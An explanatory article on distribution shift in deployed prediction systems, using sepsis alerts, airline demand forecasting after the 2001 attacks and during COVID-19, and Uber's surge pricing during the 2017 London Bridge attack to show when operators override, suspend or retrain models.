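# Halting or retraining deployed AI systems when conditions change, such as after a terrorist attack

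## Why a working prediction system can stop working

Airlines, hospitals, ride-hailing companies and social networks use software to predict things such as how many seats a flight will sell, which patient is about to get worse, or whether a video shows real violence. Engineers build these systems from records of past cases. When a terrorist attack, a pandemic or another shock changes the conditions behind those records, the predictions can go wrong even though the software has not changed. Researchers call the underlying problem distribution shift, which means that the data a system receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. The organisation running the system then has to notice the failure, decide whether to withdraw the system's outputs, find a temporary substitute, and eventually repair the system and bring it back.

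### From past cases to a score

For example, a hospital might want early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has records of thousands of past patients. Each patient's record contains a set of inputs x (temperature, heart rate, laboratory values) and the true outcome y, called the outcome label, which is 1 if the patient developed sepsis and 0 if not.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, gives each input a weight and uses a formula to turn the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program scores every past patient, compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this until further changes no longer help. Larger models have far more weights but are trained in much the same way. The trained model's score estimates P(y|x), the probability of the outcome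 given the inputs. A score of 0.3 means that roughly 30 in 100 past patients with similar readings went on to develop sepsis.

Engineers then usually stop updating the model's weights and deploy it. The reference entry *Distributional Shift* describes most such systems as static models of the world, built from historical data. The hospital also chooses a threshold, the score above which the system sends an alert. A lower threshold identifies more sick patients but also causes more false alerts about healthy ones. The system's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

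This works as long as new patients resemble the old ones. Hollister's *Here's how to check in on your AI system*, an article from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, describes two ways a shock can break that resemblance. The old patterns may no longer hold, in which case the model needs new examples, or something the designers never included may suddenly matter. For example, a travel demand model with no input for closed borders has no weight to adjust when borders close. New data alone won't add one, so someone has to redesign the model.

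### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write P(x) for how often each combination of inputs occurs and P(y) for how often each outcome occurs. The probability of seeing a given x and y together can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors moves.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but training included few dark images, so the model's estimate is poor for the new cases. Covariate shift may do no harm if the inputs move towards cases that training covered well.

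In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given outcome, P(x|y), stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses seasonal flu as an example. More people have flu in January than in June, but a person with flu has much the same symptoms in both months.

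In concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same inputs now go with a different outcome. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) describes a web shop that predicts which customers will leave, using their age and recent page visits. A competitor launches a product line for young people, and young customers who would once have stayed now leave. A change of definition can have a similar effect. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for studying shifts, mentions hospitals that replace one set of criteria for sepsis with another, so the label no longer means what it did in the training data.

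The types overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x). When flu becomes more common, the probability that a given cough means flu goes up too, so label shift normally changes P(y|x) as well. Dolin and colleagues list changed prevalence among the causes of concept drift. They also use that term only when the inputs stay the same, while Leest and colleagues apply it to any change in P(y|x). The broader usage fits shocks better, because a shock tends to change both the inputs and their relation to the outcome.

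The speed of a change matters as well as its type. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) treats a drift as an interval whose start and end coincide when the drift is sudden. In gradual drift, old and new conditions coexist for a while, and a growing share of cases comes from the new ones. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds recurrent drift, in which earlier conditions return, and cites consumer behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of sudden change. Gradual drift leaves time to collect outcomes and retrain the model. After sudden drift, the old model is wrong immediately, and the data needed to train a new one do not yet exist.

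### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have the illness that its alert is designed to detect. The alert correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. So 80 of its 170 alerts are correct, a precision of 47%.

Now a new disease arrives that produces similar readings. The number of patients with the original illness stays at 100 and the alert still catches 80, but false alarms double to 180. Staff receive 260 alerts, 53% more than before, and precision falls to 31%. The software and the threshold are the same, but a patient with a fever and a fast pulse is now less likely to have the original illness. This change is called concept drift.

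If the original illness instead becomes twice as common, and the alert still catches 80% of the ill and flags 10% of the rest, it produces 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones.

| Situation | Ill patients | Correct alerts | False alarms | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
| New disease with similar readings | 100 | 80 | 180 | 260 | 31% |
| Original illness twice as common | 200 | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |

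The last two rows look nearly alike to nurses, because the number of alerts rises by about half in both. But in one the alert has become much less trustworthy and switching it off would make sense, while in the other it is more useful than before and switching it off could be a serious mistake. The University of Michigan paused a sepsis alert in April 2020 after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later confirmed the rise but did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the alert had become less trustworthy.

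A precision of 31% is not necessarily a failure. The sepsis model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* caught 62% of cases at its chosen threshold with a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of the hospital stays, so even a modest error rate among the many patients without it produced more false alerts than correct ones. Whether a model is failing therefore depends on the precision the hospital accepted beforehand and on how many alerts its staff can handle.

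### What operators can watch, and why the truth comes late

Inputs are available immediately, so operators can compare this week's readings with those in the training data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospitals in Toronto, did this without any outcome labels. But inputs can also change for harmless reasons. In the web-shop example, the shop's own advertising to young people would change the age of its customers without making the predictions wrong. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes that detecting changes in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, typically requires labelled data.

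Outputs are just as quick to observe. A jump from 170 alerts to 260 is far larger than chance would produce in a hospital of that size, and anyone counting alerts would see it the same day. But as the table shows, nobody can tell from the count whether the extra alerts are correct.

To check a system's predictions, operators need to know the outcomes, and that takes time. A prediction about the next 30 days may need 30 days to check. Other predictions can't be checked without a laboratory result or a doctor's confirmed diagnosis, which somebody then has to enter in the record. Leest and colleagues point out that a shop may wait a month or a year before it can say that a customer has left. The system can also change the outcomes used to check it. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a useful warning can look like a false alarm in the data.

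*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports these delays for four prediction systems in one large healthcare organisation, followed for 18 to 24 months while nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Labels for transfer to intensive care typically arrived after 24 to 72 hours, labels for sepsis after 3 to 14 days, and confirmed diagnoses in outpatient clinics after two to eight weeks. Missing inputs and late data gave earlier signs of trouble, which staff could have seen at the moment of prediction.

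His results also show that checking only how well a system ranks patients by risk can miss early damage. The system that predicted deterioration kept most of its ranking ability, scoring 0.82 before deployment and 0.81 in the first six months, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, slipped sooner. The calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71. A hospital that acts when predicted risk crosses a fixed threshold needs good calibration. These slow declines in a single organisation are weaker evidence about the effects of a sudden shock, and the link with missing data is an association.

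Even when labels arrive quickly, there may be too few of them to show that precision has fallen. In a hospital a tenth the size of the one in the example, the alert would normally fire 17 times and be right 8 times. Chance alone could then put the observed precision anywhere from about 23% to 71%, so a real fall to 31% would not stand out.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, observes that the clinicians who use these systems are generally responsible for spotting and reporting emerging problems. Their complaints are fast and need no statistics, but they are more likely to reveal false alarms than missed cases, because a nurse notices an unnecessary alert much more easily than the absence of a necessary one. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of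 Standards and Technology based on expert workshops and a literature review, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) record a similar worry that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Workshop participants also said that it was often unclear what anyone should do after monitoring revealed an anomaly.

### The possible responses, from mildest to strongest

Before choosing among them, operators should rule out a technical error. A new data standard or a renamed field can look like a change in real-world conditions, and *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting such errors sometimes restores performance without changing the model.

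The mildest response is an override, in which a person replaces a single output or setting while the system keeps running. For example, a doctor might disregard one alert, or a planner might enter a different forecast. Overrides suit a few unusual cases but become impractical when there are thousands.

Changing the threshold is quick and affects every case at once, but it trades false alarms against missed cases. Suppose that in the example with the new disease, the hospital raises the threshold until false alarms are back to 90, and the alert then catches only 60 of the 100 ill patients. Precision recovers to 40%, but 20 patients who would have had an alert no longer get one. Changing the threshold also cannot repair a score that no longer separates ill patients from the others.

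Partial suspension withdraws the outputs for one place, group or topic, while full suspension withdraws them everywhere. Partial suspension makes sense when the damage is local. Operators will only know that if they have checked each group separately, because an average can hide a decline in one of them, as Dolin and colleagues warn. *dashi* recommends restricting deployment where a model does not transfer well enough between data sources. Under either kind of suspension, the work still has to be done, so the organisation needs a fallback, such as a simple rule, an older model or a human procedure. A hospital that turns off a poor alert without replacing it may be worse off than before.

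Retraining means fitting the model again, wholly or partly, on data that include the new conditions. It changes the system more deeply than a suspension, which operators can reverse in minutes, and it often happens while a suspension is in force. Operators can easily retrain too soon. Hollister argues that new data and redesign may not be worth the expense if conditions are about to change again, and she doubted in 2020 that the abrupt swings in shopping were a stable "new normal". Leest and colleagues write that a complete retrain may suit an abrupt change, an earlier version of the model may serve if old conditions have returned, and a simpler model may be enough for a short disturbance.

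The strongest response is retirement, which permanently ends use of the system. It is the right choice when the inputs no longer contain the information needed to make the prediction, or when keeping the model accurate costs more than the predictions are worth.

### Why an attack is a hard case

The most dangerous phase of a terrorist attack may last only hours. The fastest labels in Kopanitsa's four systems took at least a day to arrive. An operator who waits for proof that the predictions have failed may get it after the decision to halt or retrain no longer matters.

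Attacks are also rare. If a city has one attack in three years, a model trained on its daily records for that period has one example in 1,095 days, too few to have much effect on its weights, and the next attack will differ in place, time and method. If the data used to test the system before release contain no attack, a high score is no evidence of how the system will behave during one.

People also change their behavior in an emergency. They cancel trips, leave a district all at once, or search for and share footage they wouldn't normally look at. Some also react to the system itself. For example, a higher price sends passengers elsewhere, which changes the demand the pricing model measures next. Data from the first days therefore reflect emergency behavior that is partly a response to the system's own errors. A model retrained on those data may be wrong again by the time it is ready.

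The best response depends on how long the change will last, which nobody can be sure of on the day of an attack. Leest and colleagues propose that experts write down in advance which events could disrupt a model, what each would do to the inputs, how long it would probably last and how the engineer on duty should respond. Software then compares incoming data with these scenarios. So far they have reported results only on simulated scenarios, and the method depends on someone having anticipated roughly the right event.

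## Airline demand forecasts after 11 September 2001 and in the 2020 pandemic

After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001 and the government closed the country's airspace, the main question for US airlines was how long the drop in demand would last. Airlines already relied on software to predict bookings and decide how many seats to sell at each fare. Some passengers who stayed away came back within months and others had still not returned two years later, but airlines could not tell from early booking data how many belonged to each group.

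### Holding seats back for late buyers

Empty seats are worth nothing once a flight leaves, as the economist Pablo Spiller explained in *Even in good times, airlines depend on a hairline balancing* (The New York Times, 2001). An airline could fill the plane by selling every ticket cheaply months ahead, but it would then have no seat for the business traveller who books two days before departure and will pay several times as much. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) defines revenue management as the collection of strategies and tactics that firms use to manage demand scientifically. For an airline, a large part of this is deciding how many seats to offer at each fare and when to stop offering them.

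United Airlines' *UP from the Abyss* (2022), a slide presentation about the airline's own system, gives an example with nine fare classes on one route. The most expensive ticket costs $600 and has no advance-purchase rule, while the cheapest costs $50 and passengers must buy it 21 days ahead. The system forecasts demand from booking history, past offers, flight schedules and analysts' manual adjustments. It closes the cheaper classes when it predicts that enough customers will book later at higher fares.

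The simplest version of the calculation is Littlewood's 1972 rule. Suppose a plane has 100 seats and two fares, $150 for people who book early and $400 for people who book late. Holding back one more seat makes sense as long as the chance of selling it late, multiplied by $400, is more than the $150 the airline could have now, so the chance has to exceed 150/400, or 37.5%. If the number of late buyers on past flights followed a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance of selling the 33rd protected seat is just above 37.5%. The airline therefore holds back 33 seats and offers the other 67 at $150.

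The number of seats to hold back depends almost entirely on the forecast that late demand will average 30. If that average drops to 15 with the same spread, the airline should hold back only 18 seats. A system that still uses the old forecast will keep another 15 seats closed to discount buyers, and most of those seats will probably fly empty.

### Did airlines switch the software off in 2001?

The system's first error is to protect too many seats for high-fare passengers. Its second comes when weak bookings lower the forecast and it opens more of the cheap fare classes. That is sensible in an ordinary slump, because lower fares attract people who found the old ones too high. In late September 2001, however, many people were staying away because they were afraid to fly, and a discount does much less to bring such people back. Meanwhile, passengers who had to travel could buy cheap tickets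 that the airline would normally have closed to them. Booking counts look the same in both situations, but the relation between fares and bookings has changed, which is an example of concept drift.

Techdirt's *How To Teach Airline Fare Pricing Programs To Understand September 11th*, posted on 5 November 2001, claims that many airlines had to stop using their pricing programs for this reason. It names no airline, quotes nobody and gives no figures. The claim is plausible, but one unsourced paragraph is weak evidence of an industry-wide suspension.

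Other reports from those weeks neither confirm nor refute it. The day after the post, INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, published *Airlines Cut Post-September 11 Losses Using Operations Research and Revenue Management* (2001), in which Thomas Cook, a former American Airlines executive, called such systems more important than ever. Cook had an interest in saying so, because he had led the team that built American's system and was about to become the society's president. He did not say which airlines were still following their forecasts. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported in early October that airlines had avoided cutting fares for three weeks and that American and United then offered up to 50% off. The full discount required booking 21 days ahead, and a 25% discount required 10 days. The two airlines were therefore still charging early buyers less than late ones,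 as revenue management does, although the sale looks like a decision by managers. Airlines may have kept the systems running and overridden the fares, but none of these reports establishes that.

### A temporary fall and a lasting one

The most careful estimate of what happened to demand comes from Ito and Lee (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*. They analysed monthly US domestic traffic from January 1986 to November 2003, measured in revenue passenger miles (one paying passenger flying one mile). First they modelled how traffic normally moves with the seasons, unemployment, the size of the labour force, fuel prices, the share of low-cost airlines and fatal accidents, and they allowed separately for two wars and the 2003 SARS epidemic. Then they added two terms for the attacks:

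effect in month T = −0.075 − 0.313/T²

T is 1 in September 2001, 2 in October and so on. The first term is a lasting fall of the same size every month. The second is a temporary fall that fades quickly, because T² grows from 1 to 36 within six months. The method allows the lasting term to be zero.

Ito and Lee report a temporary fall in traffic of over 30% and a lasting one of about 7.4%. They read the coefficients directly as percentages, but the model uses the logarithm of traffic. Converting the coefficients exactly reduces the temporary fall to 27% and barely changes the lasting one. The table uses the exact conversion.

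| Month | Temporary fall | Lasting fall | Combined fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 27% | 7% | 32% |
| October 2001 | 8% | 7% | 14% |
| November 2001 | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| December 2001 | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| January 2002 | 1% | 7% | 8% |
| February 2002 | 1% | 7% | 8% |

The estimate of the lasting fall is more robust than that of the temporary fall. The government closed the airspace for two and a half days in September, so that month's fall reflects both fear and a lack of flights. When Ito and Lee gave September its own term in their model, the estimated lasting fall stayed at 7.4%, but the estimated temporary fall in October rose from 8% to about 13%. Average revenue per passenger mile also fell by a lasting 10%. The fall in both passengers and prices suggests that people wanted to fly less, since prices should have risen if airlines had merely offered fewer flights.

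An analyst in October 2001, without this table, could see that traffic was well below normal but not that about half of the fall was temporary. The rest became visible only in early 2002, when the temporary part had almost gone. By then there was another possible explanation for it, because the US economy had been weakening before the attacks. *Factors that Transformed Pricing*, an analysis by the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics, notes that the 2001 recession had already cut the revenue of the large network airlines sharply. Ito and Lee could separate the effects of the recession and the attacks because they had 15 years of earlier data on how traffic responds to unemployment, plus 27 months of data from after the attacks.

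Most earlier shocks to US air travel had faded fairly soon, which also suggested a quick recovery. When Ito and Lee applied their method to the 27 months after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, they found no lasting fall. Data on past crashes would not have helped a model much either. Thirty fatal accidents had occurred on US airlines since 1986, but deaths in accidents had almost no effect on total traffic, possibly because passengers switched to another airline.

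Some of the signs people watched at the time were misleading. The New York Times column, published a month after the attacks, called the crisis genuine "but perhaps short-term" and observed that load factors, the share of seats filled, were rising. But airlines had just dropped about a fifth of their flights. If 60 passengers are spread over 100 seats and the airline removes 20 seats, the load factor rises from 60% to 75% with no extra passengers. In Associated Press' *Airlines need sense of security to rebuild, analysts say* (2001), two analysts proposed using demand around Thanksgiving, in late November, to judge whether fear was easing. That was a sensible test of the temporary fall, which Ito and Lee estimate was mostly over by then, but strong Thanksgiving demand would not have ruled out the lasting one.

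Financial analysts also underestimated airline losses. On 28 September 2001 they expected the Dow Jones airline index to show a loss of $5.22 per share for 2002, and Knowledge at Wharton reported that they later raised the figure to $25.31. The professors it interviewed attributed much of the error to excessive optimism about the economy, so misjudging how long fear would last can't explain all of it.

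Ito and Lee could not rule out that demand was still recovering very slowly when their data ended. They may also have understated the attacks' total effect on demand, because they treated all unemployment as a separate cause even though the attacks probably destroyed some jobs.

A national average would also have been a poor correction for individual routes. Between the year to June 2001 and the year to June 2003, passenger numbers fell by 26% on trips under 250 miles and by about 1% on trips over 2,500 miles. Ito and Lee attribute much of this to the new security checks, which made short flights slower relative to driving or taking the train. An airline that cut every forecast by 7% would have had forecasts that were far too high for its short routes and too low for its longest ones.

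### How quickly should a forecast adapt?

If nobody knows how long a fall will last, it is tempting to let the software find out by making it respond faster. Exponential smoothing, a simple and widely used forecasting method, shows what this costs. After each period it computes

new forecast = α × latest demand + (1 − α) × old forecast

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. A small α means that the forecast leans on its history, and a large one means that it follows the latest figure. Suppose demand has been 100 for a long time, drops suddenly to 70 and stays there. After n periods the forecast is 70 + 30(1 − α)ⁿ.

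| Periods since the drop | Forecast at α = 0.1 | Forecast at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 97 | 85 |
| 2 | 94 | 78 |
| 4 | 90 | 72 |
| 10 | 80 | 70 |

With the small weight, the forecast is still 10 too high after ten periods, or ten months if the forecast is monthly. The large weight makes it almost right after four periods.

But demand also varies at random, and a forecast that follows every change follows the random ones too. If the variations are independent from one period to the next, the variance they cause in the forecast is α/(2 − α) times the variance of demand. That is 0.053 for α = 0.1 and 0.333 for α = 0.5, roughly six times as much. If demand typically differs from its average by 10, the slow forecast (α = 0.1) typically varies by about 2.3 and the fast one (α = 0.5) by about 5.8. An airline using the fast forecast would have this extra error on every ordinary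 day in the years between shocks.

The fast setting also does worse when a drop is brief. If demand falls to 70 for a single period and then returns to 100, the fast forecast for the next period is 85, and the slow one is 97.

The fall in 2001 was partly brief and partly lasting, so neither setting fits it well. Demand here starts at 100 and follows the combined falls in the first table, and both weights are applied month by month. In November demand is about 90, while the slow forecast is 96 and the fast one is 85. In February demand is 92 and the forecasts are 94 and 90. Every month from October to February, the slow forecast is too high, so the airline holds too many seats for late buyers, and the fast one is too low, so it sells too many seats cheaply.

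A person can improve on both by adding information that the bookings do not contain. An analyst might reset the forecast to 80 by hand, or raise α for a few periods. Reuters Events' *Why statistics + storytelling = reliable revenue management* recommends asking the sales, marketing and scheduling departments whether a dip was a one-time event or a real shift in demand. This helps most when the cause is unclear, which it rarely is after an attack.

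### United turns off its forecasts in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic caused the same problem on a larger scale and for longer. Skift's *Airlines Tweak Their Pricing Strategies to Adopt New Ways to Boost Revenue* reported that demand had fallen by more than 70% on many routes and that the plunge had "stumped" the pricing software.

United's slides are much better evidence of a suspension than anything from 2001, because they come from the airline itself. United first cut its schedules sharply, and unpredictable numbers of passengers did not show up. For the early phases that followed, the slides list "excess capacity" and, beside it, the decision to "turn off" the forecasts. United does not give dates for this, describe the rule that replaced the forecasts or report any effect on revenue.

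Excess capacity probably explains the decision. A forecast of late demand is useful when seats are scarce, because a cheap sale today can displace an expensive one later. If a plane has 100 seats and only 40 people are likely to want one at any fare, no sale displaces another. The airline still has to choose its prices, but it loses little by ignoring a forecast of how many seats to hold for late buyers. The suspension therefore cost little revenue when the forecasts were at their worst. Uber suspended automatic pricing during the 2017 London Bridge attack, but doing without it was harder because cars were scarce.

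Bringing the forecasts back was harder because travel restrictions kept changing and United's schedule was more volatile than ever before. Each wave of infections also differed from the last, so data from one recovery were a poor guide to the next. The revenue management team relied on its system's existing features, such as blended forecasts, which combine several estimates. It also wanted features the system lacked, including more types of passenger and a "top-down" forecast, which estimates demand for a large group of flights and then divides it among them. This helps when single flights have too few bookings to learn from.

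By 2022 United was planning a forecast that would also use competitors' offers, United's own alternative flights and other data. This addresses a weakness that both shocks exposed: past bookings do not show why people book. The slides describe the lessons of the pandemic as refining United's earlier plans without revolutionizing them.

### Delete, down-weight or keep the shock data

A shock can distort forecasts again long after it has passed, because the bookings made during it become part of the historical data. Many forecasts use data from the same season a year earlier, so without a correction, the low bookings of September 2001 would have lowered those forecasts for September 2002.

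The simplest remedy is to replace the distorted figure. *Case 3 Air Arkansas* (Gardner, 2008), a teaching exercise about a fictional airline, gives students four years of monthly figures for revenue per passenger mile. It tells them that the September 2001 value is clearly distorted and should be replaced with a more representative one before applying exponential smoothing. This works well for one unusual month. But if an airline had replaced every month that looked low, it would have erased the lasting fall along with the temporary one, and on Ito and Lee's estimates its traffic forecasts would have stayed about 8% too high.

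Airlines now have tools for this in their software. Jander's *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times* describes those in the revenue management systems sold by PROS, his employer. Analysts can "censor" a period so that the system treats its data as missing. Recording zero demand would be a mistake, because a cancelled flight has no bookings however many people wanted to travel. Passengers from cancelled flights also rebook onto later ones, where the system may count them as new demand. Analysts can then apply an "influence", a manual adjustment of the forecast up or down. In one example, demand on a route collapses for ten weeks while flights continue. The analyst censors those weeks and raises the next quarter's forecast modestly to allow for the expected rebound.

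Jander recommends censoring data that do not reflect the demand analysts expect to return, and reviewing that decision as conditions change. The review matters because analysts can misjudge what demand will return, as they did in 2001. He gives worked examples but no measurements of how much the tools help.

*Identifying and responding to outlier demand in revenue management* (2021) offers some evidence for adjusting forecasts promptly. In its tests, doing so earned substantially more revenue than ignoring outlier demand. Its method compares the whole curve of a flight's bookings over time with the usual curves and flags unusual ones, even while the flight is still on sale. However, the method looks for flights that differ from the rest. After an attack nearly every flight is unusual, so the change is easy to detect, but it is hard to decide what to forecast instead.

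Data from before a shock can also stay useful. Heo, Viverit and Pereira (2023), in *Does historical data still matter for demand forecasting*, studied a 32-room hotel on the Italian island of Elba in the summer of 2020. Their method adds the reservations already made for a given night to an estimate of the bookings still to come. One version based that estimate on recent weeks only, and the other also used the same season in 2015 to 2019. The two had similar accuracy one day ahead, but at 28 days ahead the average error was 23.9% without the older data and 4.6% with it.

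The design probably explains much of this success. Current reservations tie the forecast to present conditions, so the older years are needed only to estimate the bookings still to come. But the result comes from a single holiday hotel that stayed busy in 2020, when many city hotels were struggling. Heo and colleagues also did not test the effect of keeping, deleting or down-weighting data from the shock period itself. The reasonable rule is for the operator to exclude those data if it has good grounds to think the shock is temporary, keep a copy, and restore them if demand fails to recover.

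### Programs that work from the present

Some airline programs, such as those that reschedule aircraft and crews, don't depend on past demand. After the airspace closed in 2001, aircraft and crews were scattered across the wrong airports, and each airline had to rebuild its schedule. InformationWeek's *How IT Helped An Airline Recover* (2001) reports that staff at Continental Airlines began with pen and paper. They had three new programs for rescheduling aircraft, pilots and flight crews, but had used them only once, after a flood closed Houston's main airport, and trusted their own methods more. The task soon overwhelmed them, so they asked the airline's engineers to adapt the programs, which had been built for the closure of a single airport, to the whole network.

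The programs rescheduled the fleet in 20 hours. Continental's staff estimated that the job would have taken 250 person-hours by hand, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since 25 people could do that much work in ten hours. A better comparison is the earlier flood, from which Continental recovered in eight hours when it would normally have needed 72. *A New Era for Crew Recovery at Continental Airlines*, an article on the crew program, CrewSolver, confirms that the airline used it after the attacks and recovered quickly. Continental estimated that CrewSolver saved it about $40 million in 2001 during major disruptions, including a snowstorm and the flood as well as the attacks.

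These programs probably kept working after the attacks because of the kind of information they use. A 2003 lecture on schedule recovery from MIT OpenCourseWare assumes that controllers know the present state of the system, including where their resources are and which are available. CrewSolver then searches for the cheapest way to cover the open flights within the legal and contractual rules. After an attack, staff can enter the crews' new locations the same day, and a pilot's location still determines which flights the pilot can reach in the same way as before. The programs had assumed that only one airport would close, which was no longer true after the attacks, but engineers could find and change that assumption without waiting for new data.

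Continental also began basing business decisions on more recent data. Before the attacks, its executives saw little value in daily financial figures from every airport because traffic was normally predictable. Afterwards, they used load factors from the first two days of renewed flying to decide how many flights and jobs to cut, and on 15 September the airline announced it would lay off 20% of its workforce. Two days is a small sample, and these days were highly abnormal. Other large airlines reached similar conclusions several days later, which suggests that the decision was reasonable, though they were all responding to the same early slump.

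Airlines have since extended the Continental approach. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google and Lufthansa began developing in 2019 and that Swiss International Air Lines, a Lufthansa subsidiary, now uses every day. Before that, Swiss controllers repaired disruptions largely by hand. Separate programs handled aircraft and crews, which caused trouble when, for example, a larger plane needed a crew with different qualifications. The new system considers aircraft, passengers and crew together. It lists possible departure times and aircraft types for each flight, then looks for the combination with the lowest total cost.

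The system has to produce a plan within minutes, because a plan to move passengers to a flight leaving in half an hour is useless if the calculation takes 45 minutes. It therefore accepts a good solution during the day, and a second program improves the schedule overnight, when fewer things go wrong. The system also leaves gaps in some aircraft's schedules so that they can cover for a plane that breaks down.

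Davies and colleagues report savings of €12 million so far and expect €30 million a year once the whole group uses the system. Part of the savings comes from assigning the most fuel-efficient aircraft better, not from better recovery. The disruptions they describe are everyday ones such as headwinds, illness and missed connections. The system still depends partly on the past, because it needs a price for each inconvenience to passengers, including the revenue the airline may lose if they book elsewhere next time. Engineers set those prices by hand with the controllers, and after an attack the controllers might have to set them again.

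## Uber's surge pricing during the 2017 London Bridge attack

Uber's surge pricing, like the programs Continental used to rebuild its schedule, works mainly from present conditions, so it doesn't depend on the future resembling the past. On the night of 3 June 2017, it probably measured the demand for cars in London correctly. But that demand came partly from people fleeing a terrorist attack, and the software raised their fares until Uber's staff turned surge pricing off by hand.

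### How surge pricing works

Uber explains that surge pricing starts automatically when an area has more riders than available drivers. The app then charges a multiple of the normal fare, so a £10 trip costs £21 at a surge of 2.1. It sets prices separately for each small zone and updates them often, and drivers can see on a map where fares are high. Uber's *How surge pricing works* says riders can either pay more or wait.

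Suppose 100 people in one zone request a car and only 50 drivers are free. The app doubles the fare. Forty people decide to wait or take the bus, and ten more drivers arrive, so the remaining 60 people each get a car. At the normal fare, only 50 people would get one. Surge pricing therefore adds ten rides, but it also gives the cars to the people most willing and able to pay.

### From the first emergency call to the suspension

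Three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge at 22:06, according to the Chief Coroner of England and Wales' *Regulation 28 Report on Action to Prevent Future Deaths* (2019). They then stabbed people around Borough Market. The attack killed eight people and lasted about ten minutes, until armed police shot the men.

CNNMoney's *Uber criticized for surge pricing after London terror attack* (2017) reports that the first emergency calls came at 22:08, and that Uber suspended surge pricing near the attack at 22:50 and across central London at 23:40. However, Emmerson (2019), who led the London Ambulance Service, says in *Statement from our Chief Executive* that the service received its first call at 22:07. His time is more reliable because it comes from the service that took the call, and it makes Uber's delays 43 and 93 minutes rather than 42 and 92. The table adds the public warnings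 that Snopes, a fact-checking site, found.

| Time | Event | Minutes after the first ambulance call |
|---|---|---|
| 22:07 | Ambulance service receives a report of a road collision | 0 |
| 22:16 | Armed police reach the attackers and shoot them | 9 |
| 22:28 | Police post their first warning on Twitter | 21 |
| 22:37 | Ambulance planners tell people on Twitter to avoid the area | 30 |
| 22:50 | Uber suspends surge pricing near the attack | 43 |
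| 23:40 | Uber suspends it across central London | 93 |
| 03:58 | Police publish their first statement on their website | 351 |

### Uber's account and its critics

In *London Bridge Attack*, Elvidge (2017), Uber's general manager in London, defended the company by saying that it suspended surge pricing around the attack "as soon as we heard about the incident". International Business Times reports that staff heard about it from the BBC. Uber also told Snopes that it had acted a few minutes after the first media reports and before the first police statement. Uber did act before the police published a statement on their website, but 22 minutes after they had posted a warning on Twitter.

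In *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Terror Attack*, Edelstein attributes the delay to surge pricing having to be turned off manually. But if Elvidge's account is right, staff heard about the attack only near the end of the first 43 minutes, and then acted quickly. The next 50 minutes are harder to explain, because Uber knew about the attack by then but left surge pricing on in the rest of central London. Elvidge says only that the wider suspension followed "shortly afterwards".

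Riders accused Uber of profiteering, and The Independent's *London terror attack* reports claims that taxi drivers were offering free rides while Uber charged several times its normal fare. Some riders also disputed Uber's account of when it suspended surge pricing. ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack* cites a claim that surge pricing continued past midnight, and IBTimes UK's *'Lower than low'* mentions others who said the suspension took about two hours. These claims came from unverified social media posts, but Uber's times also come only from the company, and none of the reports cites pricing records that could confirm either account. Snopes rejected the suggestion that someone at Uber had decided to raise prices, because the software raised them automatically.

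Uber made rides from the affected area free and issued the refunds on 4 June. The refunds compensated people who had taken a ride but did not help anyone who had closed the app because they could not afford a fare 2.1 times the normal one. They may also have missed people farther away. International Business Times quotes a rider who reported being charged £40 for a £7 trip from Knightsbridge to Victoria, several kilometres west of London Bridge.

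### Accurate measurement, unacceptable result

Uber's surge pricing during the London Bridge attack had the wrong objective for an emergency, a different problem from the inaccurate passenger forecasts airlines had after the 2001 attacks. The software was designed to balance riders and drivers by changing the price. Most people accept that on an ordinary Saturday night, but far fewer accept it when riders are fleeing an attack. The software could count every request and free driver correctly and still set a fare that Uber itself did not want to charge.

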